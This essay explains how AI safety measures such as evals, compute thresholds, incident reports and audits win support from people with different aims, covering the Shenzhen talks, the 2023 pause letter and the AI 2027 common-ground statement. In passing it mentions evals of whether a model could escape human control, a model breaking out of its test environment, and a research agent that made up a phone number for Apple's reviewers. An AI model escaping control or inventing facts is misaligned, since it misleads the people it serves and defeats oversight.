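# Agreeing on AI Safety Measures While Disagreeing on Their Purpose

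## What it means to agree on a rule but not on its purpose

People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour for different reasons. One driver wants fewer deaths on the road, another cares mostly about fuel or noise, and many have never thought about it. A police officer can stop a car going 75 without knowing which of them is right. The reasons start to matter when somebody asks whether the limit worked, because it can reduce deaths without saving fuel, or the reverse.

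When people agree on a rule or outcome but not on the deeper reasons for it, legal theorists call this an incompletely theorized agreement. Much AI policy since 2023 has taken this form. Governments, companies and campaigners have backed tests of AI models, rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation, duties to report incidents, and outside audits. Some hope to prevent a catastrophe, while others want to reduce harms that AI already causes or to keep their country ahead of its rivals.

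### Sunstein's definition

The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures on how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. His main example is judges, who have many cases, little time, and colleagues with different views of liberty and equality. Sunstein argues that they agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, and leave the large principles alone. People who agree that the law should protect labor unions likewise have different reasons. Some value unions as democratic bodies, some as a means to industrial peace, and some as a protection for basic rights.

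Sunstein also uses the speed limit as an example, but to make a slightly different point. People may agree that a limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to a defendant called Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. So an agreement can be incompletely theorized either because the parties hold rival theories or because they hold none. AI policy has both kinds of supporter. An official who votes for a testing requirement may have a settled view of the dangers AI poses, or may only think that testing sounds prudent.

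Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of incompletely theorized agreement, according to where the agreement sits between general theory and particular cases.

- **Agreement on an abstraction.** People accept a general principle and disagree about what it requires. They favor racial equality and divide over affirmative action. Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely specified, and notes that the new constitutions of Eastern Europe owed their adoption partly to abstract clauses of this sort.
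- **Agreement on a mid-level principle.** Here the parties share neither the theory above the principle nor the applications below it. They may hold that government must not discriminate by race, with no common account of equality, and still disagree about whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe.
- **Agreement on a particular outcome, with a low-level reason.** The parties know who wins the case, or what the rule requires, and can give a modest justification that fits several larger theories. They may accept that a person must show "disability", under a fixed definition, to receive social security benefits, without any theory of which disabled people deserve what.

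Sunstein treats "low-level" as a relative term, like "big" or "old", and no formula marks where a low-level reason stops and a theory begins. He is most interested in agreement on outcomes. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how people who find that they disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) uses only two kinds of agreement, those on abstract formulations and those on particular practices. He argues that people need the abstract agreements to make a constitution and the particular ones to live under it.

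### Human control, as agreed in Shenzhen

Talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026 illustrate agreement on an abstraction. The two presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that it took place amid a dispute over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. In September they had already agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They had also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's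 name for AI in general.

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters that both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific. He said the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which mentions neither guardrails nor weapons. It reports as Xi's statement, rather than as a joint agreement, that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control.

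Hardly anyone objects to human control in the abstract, but applying it to specific cases is harder. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and a drone strike on a single truck falls under the first phrase but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear whether a commander who approves a machine's list of targets in bulk counts as an involved human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. According to the South China Morning Post, the two countries had accepted in 2024 that only humans, and not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders would have a hard time checking that promise too, but it is clear what would break it because it concerns one kind of weapon and one decision.

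Thorbecke's English wording of the Chinese line refers to AI's "security risks", while Xinhua's refers to "safety risks". Mandarin has one word, *anquan*, for both, which probably explains the difference. Readers worried about runaway machines and readers worried about foreign hackers can both find their concern in the Chinese word.

A less charitable reading is that the presidents agreed to very little and each side then described the meeting to suit itself. On the day of the talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The public accounts are too thin to rule out that reading, and an abstract agreement is hard to tell from no agreement until a specific case comes up.

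### Who fills in the blanks

Someone eventually has to decide how an agreed rule applies to particular cases. Sunstein makes this point about American regulatory agencies, many of which exist only because legislators could agree on vague words, requiring that regulation be "feasible" or "reasonable", or that it provide "a margin of safety". An agency official who took no part in the agreement then has to turn the margin of safety into a number of parts per million. The legislator who hoped for a strict rule and the one who hoped for a cheap rule both voted yes, but the number will satisfy only one of them.

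AI measures often require a definite act but leave its purpose about as vague as "a margin of safety". Take a law that requires developers to test their most capable models before release. It looks like an agreement on a particular outcome, because developers must do something by a certain date and an inspector can see whether they did it. But if the legislators don't say what to test for or which result should stop a release, the people who write the tests will decide, and they may be government scientists or the developer's own staff.

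The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious or moral doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, presents this idea and Sunstein's as versions of the same advice, to look for common ground on shallower questions when people cannot settle the deep ones. Sunstein sees the two as opposites, because Rawls is more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions, while he is more interested in how people who disagree about principles can agree on a case.

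### The proposal for AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes a fuzzy split among the researchers who advised governments on AI. Some worked on near-term problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worked on the long-term prospect of systems capable enough to threaten whole societies. The two groups differed over how much uncertainty a policymaker should tolerate before acting, and over what counts as evidence, such as whether an odd failure in a present-day system is a small preview of how a much more powerful one would fail.

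Stix and Maas did not try to answer that. They proposed that the two groups set the question aside wherever the disagreement looks intractable for now and they share an urgent practical problem. They worried that officials would treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups and listen to none of them. They argued from history. Nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly in the early 2000s and, by their account, lost a chance to shape policy. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete policy goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty. These cases make the proposal plausible but don't prove much, because Stix and Maas picked them as illustrations and claim only that division "may have contributed" to the nanotechnologists' poor showing.

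They named four areas where the two groups could back the same policies:

- norms for researchers about publishing work that others could misuse
- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- protection of citizens from opaque systems that steer what they see and believe

The reasons would differ in each case. Someone with near-term concerns might support limits on opaque steering because of commercial surveillance, and someone with long-term concerns because a future government could use such tools to lock in its own values indefinitely. The four do not include tests, compute thresholds, incident reports or audits. Stix and Maas come closest when they illustrate what real convergence would look like with a certification scheme that has named safety tests, which they contrast with the empty principle that developers should "ensure responsible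 AI development".

*Bridging the Gap* also divides the debate into only two camps. It treats competition between states as a rival way of framing AI, one that other groups might entrench first. By 2026, officials who saw AI as a contest between countries were negotiating the guardrails themselves, so the agreements of the past few years have had at least three kinds of supporter.

### Three aims

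The first aim is to prevent catastrophe. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI contributes to mass death, loss of human control, or damage on a comparable scale. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, three people who took part in a trip devoted to loss of control state this concern. They describe loss of control as the risk that AI becomes too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. They came to the concern from philosophy, engineering and national security, so their agreement was itself incompletely theorized. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese government has raised the concern too, explicitly adding the risk of losing control to a policy framework it published in September 2026.

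Other supporters care first about present harms, meaning those AI already causes to identifiable people, such as biased hiring decisions or chatbots that endanger minors. The AI Now Institute, a research group founded in New York in 2017, has long worked on such problems, including algorithmic discrimination and workplace surveillance. People with this aim now share platforms with supporters who have other aims. In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, Hendrix (2026) moderated a Washington panel on what AI governance demands now that included Amba Kak of AI Now and speakers from the Council on Foreign Relations and the Center for a New American Security.

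The aim Bessent's Treasury has stated most openly is national competitiveness, meaning a country's economic, technical and security position relative to rival states. In May 2026, while American and Chinese delegations were discussing a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). After Shenzhen, he insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and added that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. On this view, a guardrail is welcome as long as it does not make the United States lose its lead.

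One person can hold more than one of these aims, but the aims compete for attention. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) discussed all three together and asked whether fears about human survival were drawing attention away from more immediate threats. Thorbecke is relaxed about mixed motives and thinks that appeals to each side's self-interest may achieve more than a top-down accord. Chinese officials publicly dismiss talk of existential threats as American fearmongering, Thorbecke notes, but a party that prizes control has its own reasons to restrain autonomous machines. This is Sunstein's mechanism with governments in place of judges, and it is unclear how much governments can do together before their different reasons lead them to disagree about what to do.

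### Four measures

An *evaluation*, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester chooses a set of tasks, runs the model on them, scores the results by a fixed rule and compares the score with a yardstick such as the performance of human experts. Some evals test a capability, such as whether a model can write working attack software. Testing a tendency, such as whether the model deceives its users when nobody has asked it to, requires a different eval. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned an outside party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. An eval of that kind produces a finding but doesn't establish how bad a finding has to be before the developer should hold the model back.

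A *compute threshold* is a rule that applies once a model's training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate that number as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule set at 10²⁵ would cover it and a rule set at 10²⁶ would not. A developer can work this out before training begins, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. Thresholds also complicate the term *frontier model*. It ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but some laws define it by a compute threshold instead, and a very capable model with an economical training run can then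 fall outside the definition.

An *incident report* is a notice to an authority or a database that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Most of the argument is over which incidents to report. A supporter who worries about present harms wants reports of cases like a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. One who worries about catastrophe may care more about a near miss that hurt nobody, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Lawmakers can agree that developers must report "serious incidents" well before they agree on which of these is serious. They also have to decide who receives the reports and whether to make them public.

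An *independent audit* is an examination of a developer's models or practices by a body the developer does not control. An auditor may run evals, but can also read internal records, interview staff and check whether the company did what it promised. Control is a matter of degree, since the developer often pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and has a say over publication. Tencent's recent 81-page report on its Hy4 model, which Thorbecke mentions, included evaluations by independent third parties. Most Chinese developers have offered less than this, but an audit whose author can publish without the company would go further.

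### Four questions to ask of a bargain

Votes and signatures show who agreed to a measure. People's reasons for agreeing are harder to establish, because those who want a measure to pass tend to give whichever reason will persuade the listener, and some of them have no settled reason.

A success criterion is the observable result people will use to judge a measure. For a speed limit, it might be deaths per million miles driven. Supporters with different aims would choose different criteria, which gives them a motive to avoid choosing any. Neither president is on record as naming one in Shenzhen.

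Test results, incident reports and audit findings arrive after the parties agree on a measure, and they may suit one group of supporters better than another. The parties' response is informative, whether they tighten the measure, relax it, argue about what the evidence means, or leave the evidence unread.

To tell whether a measure worked, researchers need a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without it. Road deaths may fall in the year after a new speed limit because cars have better brakes, so a careful researcher looks for similar roads where the limit stayed the same. Researchers can sometimes do something similar for biased hiring software by comparing employers who fall under a rule with employers who do not. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have no earlier rate to compare with and cannot observe what would have happened if developers had skipped the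 tests.

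## Two joint statements: the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 list by rival forecasters

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the letter had more than 1,800 signatures by March 31, and four experts whose work it cited had voiced concern about it. Within two months, the letter had more than 50,000 signatures.

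The pause would have covered only the largest training runs. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the signatories for their reasons. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, including retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

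Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement, signed by people in industry, that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

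Their worries varied just as much. James Koppel, a software researcher, feared extinction and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected to companies releasing products they did not understand, which he called "bad engineering". Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about countries using the technology for war. Others talked about misinformation, lonely people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, or a few companies taking all the money.

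They also had different ideas of what the letter might achieve. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it made it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Winfield wanted to reach regulators. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. The letter drew that attention but did not bring about the moratorium it called for.

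The sample is small, and people who answer a student's email may differ from those who ignore it. The study can show that motives varied, but not how common each one was among 50,000 people.

Developers did not pause, and by late 2025 they had moved on to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Reiner guessed in 2023 that the letter had slowed companies somewhat, but said nobody could know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster.

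Calls to slow down returned in 2026, this time from inside the industry. Newsroom America, a news site, reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a three-step plan to pace AI development. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, according to a dispatch in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). There is little reason to credit the 2023 letter for this delay, which involved one model at one company and came more than three years later.

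### Two views of where AI is going

In 2025 five forecasters tried a different kind of joint statement. They came from two camps that had been debating each other in public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence within a year. Their argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI company uses its models to do AI research, the research produces better models, and those models do the next round faster. Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, replied to the other camp in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which put the start of this loop two to ten years away.

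Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the other view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. In their account, a new AI method changes little until somebody builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organizations rearrange their work around it. Each step limits how quickly the method can have an effect. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

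Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases where doctors had already spotted the infection.

Kokotajlo's group replied that the most eager adopters set the pace, rather than the most careful. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said that this had mostly happened without any decision by hospitals. The adopters that matter most in their scenario are the AI companies, which face little regulation and know the technology well.

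The main disagreement is about what happens once a company automates its own research. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress would speed up enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would still have to wait for data and experience from the outside world, and this affects the policies they favor. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather build resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and they treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a policy goal in its own right.

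### What the rivals agreed on

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) includes a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*. In July, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at a workshop hosted by a research center at Georgetown University, looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who was also there, wrote a first draft of the joint statement from his conversations with both camps, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

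*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* came out in Asterisk in November 2025. Some of its eleven points are forecasts, and others are policies that the authors considered sensible whichever camp turned out to be right. They agreed, for instance, that alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations, was unsolved, and that people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

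The authors gave some reasons jointly and left others out. In the table below, "inferred" marks a purpose that a camp did not state for that policy but that fits its other writing. The stated reason for audits in the right-hand column comes from a later paper that Narayanan co-wrote, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026).

| Shared policy | What the *AI 2027* authors want it for | What Narayanan and Kapoor want it for |
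|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety measures | Inferred: outsiders can follow how far a company has automated its research | Inferred: better evidence, which reduces uncertainty |
| Independent auditors test models during and after training | Inferred: auditors catch a misaligned model before its developer relies on it | Stated in 2026: outside testers often find what company teams miss |
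| Stronger whistleblower protection | Inferred: employees may be the only people who can reveal a hidden jump in capability | Inferred: a source of evidence that companies do not control |
| Governments build technical expertise | Inferred: officials can recognize runaway progress and step in | Inferred: officials can organize defenses outside the AI companies |
| No AI control of critical systems | Stated: nobody can yet show that an AI is safe enough | Stated: people should stay in control of AI as a tool |
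| Governments watch for secret, rapid self-improvement | Stated: it could lead to an explosion of capability | Stated: they doubt that, but accept that they could be wrong |

The two camps accept the same rule for critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and data centers, for now, but they may disagree later. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* forecasters allow that people might one day hand important decisions to AI, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

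The two camps' reasons differed most on secret self-improvement, but they supported the same policy. One camp expected an intelligence explosion, while the other wanted to know if its theory was failing. Narayanan and Kapoor had written elsewhere that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. Both camps wanted companies to tell the public promptly about capabilities, safety incidents and test results.

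### The forecasts after one year

The five authors defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. They expected that it would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AIs would still not be able to "independently discover new science". Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, only barely agreed. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, all later than their medians when they published the scenario.

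In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Since Alpoge took part, someone could still say that the AI had not worked independently.

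More proofs quickly followed, and Mowshowitz noted that Google was now producing them too. The forecasters did not define "science" or "independently", so a strict reader could exclude mathematics, or any proof produced with a human partner. On a looser reading, AI had already done what they expected it to still be unable to do in early 2029, which was more than two years away.

The forecast may still hold for open-ended research, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor a partial defense. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check, such as a proof, and its performance on tasks a computer can't check, such as choosing a good research question. When their team had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

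The forecast about strong AGI fared differently. It has not failed, since 2029 is still ahead, but some of the people who made it stopped believing it. The change came late and suddenly:

- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
- In the spring Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
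- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their dates had barely changed.
- On November 10 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the essay's definition of strong AGI. The upper half of that range contradicts the joint forecast, and even the lower end is a large chance for something the five had thought unlikely with an extra year allowed.

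Their biggest piece of evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, which matches the AI-driven speedup of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

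Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. This is an awkward case for the shared policies because an independent body looked inside a company for signs of self-improvement, as all five authors wanted, and the public still saw only part of what it found.

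### What each camp did next

Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view in 2026 but said what would overturn it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. On November 10, the day the new *AI 2027* forecasts came out, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization called STABL. They expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought people and organizations would change more slowly than the technology.

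Neither camp appears to have dropped any of the shared policies by early December 2026. Lifland and his coauthors now also want an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they criticize people who make it their main protection against AI.

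Narayanan and Kokotajlo's group show signs of converging in their views on AI self-improvement. In a note on an Anthropic chart of research automation, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from an intelligence explosion, because between those tasks people still do work that nobody can write down as instructions. He thought this human bottleneck was good for safety. A closed loop in which AI improves itself without people could remove it, and he called such a loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. They still disagree about how likely the loop is, but both now single it out for government action.

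At the end of the Asterisk essay, its authors said they were working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures was coming. No joint metrics seem to have appeared, and each camp has developed its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate how much AI speeds up research. Kapoor and Narayanan run a project called CRUX, which gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and studies closely what they do. None of the *AI 2027* authors signed the first CRUX paper, though it cites the essay.

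In that first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Kapoor and colleagues report that it succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Writing the app cost $25, and checking on Apple's review accounted for nearly all of the $1,000 total. The result is relevant to another of the joint forecasts, that AIs might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Getting through Apple's forms is substantial progress, but a single success is little evidence of how often the agent would fail.

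### Stated reasons and concrete demands

The pause letter made a precise demand but gave reasons that many of its signers rejected. Struckman and Kupiec credit the precision with bringing those signers together. It also let people check six months later whether developers had complied, which would have been impossible if the letter had asked only for "responsible AI". But an outsider could not tell from the signatures that Vardi and Koppel had signed for different reasons. A government hoping to satisfy the signers would not have known whether to start with chatbot misinformation or human extinction.

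The 2025 essay lists disagreements along with agreements, which helped when the evidence changed. Lifland and Kokotajlo could drop the forecast for 2029 and keep the audits, because their case for audits had never depended on it. The essay's policies are vaguer than a six-month pause. It calls for auditors to test models "regularly" but does not specify how often, against what standard, or which result should stop a release. Anthropic could point to METR's report as an independent audit, and the five authors might not agree on whether the redacted version counts. Their rule against AI control of nuclear weapons is much clearer.

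In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organization RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose an even more abstract agreement, based on two conditions for benefiting from AI. Humans must keep "meaningful agency" while living alongside it, and a global security architecture must keep rival powers stable enough to make that possible. They hope to turn a polarized debate toward concrete strategies. Their conditions are about as easy to accept as the human control that Trump and Xi endorsed in Shenzhen, but a regulator would need much more detail to know what to require.

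The essay's agreement has lasted, but this is weak evidence that stating reasons openly makes an agreement last. The 2023 letter asked companies to pause for six months in a race they were trying to win, whereas the essay's five authors gave up nothing by signing.

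## Compute thresholds: one number with several jobs

The 2023 pause letter asked developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not explain how to measure power. The Biden administration needed a measure that companies could apply to their own plans, and it chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Its executive order of October 30, 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later laws adopted the same threshold or one a tenth as large. Supporters of these laws wanted the threshold to serve different purposes, and each purpose calls for a different number.

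### Counting a training run

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token comes from how a model is trained. To predict one token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so engineers count only those.

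The hardware gives a second estimate:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Thirty thousand chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, take about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars and draws tens of megawatts of power, so a company would struggle to keep it secret.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for using training compute partly because developers know the amount early, outsiders can in principle verify it, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. They considered it the best available first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but warned against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

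The total depends on what a developer counts. In distillation, for example, engineers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model's own training run may use little compute even though the larger one's used a lot. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends on the steps leading to the final system, mainly to close this loophole. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was narrower, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

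### The lines lawmakers drew

According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, training compute is the most common way for laws to define a frontier model. The main lines are these:

| Measure | Line, in operations | What crossing it meant | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports its training and safety tests to the federal government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
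| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | EU presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model and manage its risks | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, if training also cost over $100 million | Developer adopts a safety protocol and can face lawsuits | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Company needs a license to send a closed model's weights to most countries | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
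| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Developer discloses how it handles catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Large developer publishes a safety framework and reports incidents | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |

Illinois has since enacted a law on similar lines, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report that compares the three states.

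Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the best model on the market in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU threshold therefore covered GPT-4, while the American one was meant for the next generation of models. The EU threshold is also more flexible. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

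When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that other critics expected a fixed threshold to catch routine development while missing smaller, more efficient models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The new law mainly required disclosure, which made the threshold easier to accept, although the arguments against it had not changed.

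### Why the same number suited different people

Some supporters wanted the threshold to flag dangerous capability. This purpose is clearest in the 2023 order's separate threshold for biology, which is a thousand times lower than the general one because a small specialized model might help someone design a pathogen. A threshold for this purpose should sit just below the smallest training run that could produce the dangerous capability, and it should come down as training methods improve.

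Others wanted to spare small firms. SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold let its backers tell startups that the bill did not apply to them. A compute threshold with this purpose should be set above what a small firm can afford and should rise as computing gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029.

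The Diffusion Framework used the compute threshold to keep the most advanced models among the United States and its allies. Requiring a license for a closed model is pointless when a rival can download one just as good, so the framework exempted closed models less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. The right threshold for this purpose depends on what rivals already have, and it can change whenever a company releases an open model.

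In 2023 these purposes hardly conflicted. Only a few rich companies, most of them American, could afford a training run near 10²⁶ operations, and they also had the most capable models. A legislator could vote for the threshold without deciding whether it was meant to measure danger, wealth or strategic value.

The compute threshold was never a proxy for present harms. A hiring tool with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, can unfairly reject thousands of applicants, yet training it takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. The sepsis predictor that missed two thirds of hospital cases was also far too small for any of these thresholds. People who care most about such harms would regulate by use, as the EU AI Act does in a separate part that covers hiring, credit and schooling regardless of compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*,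 from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concedes that frontier rules would address only a small fraction of the policy problems AI creates.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed the compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected that the world's AI computing would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models that companies would release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

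| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

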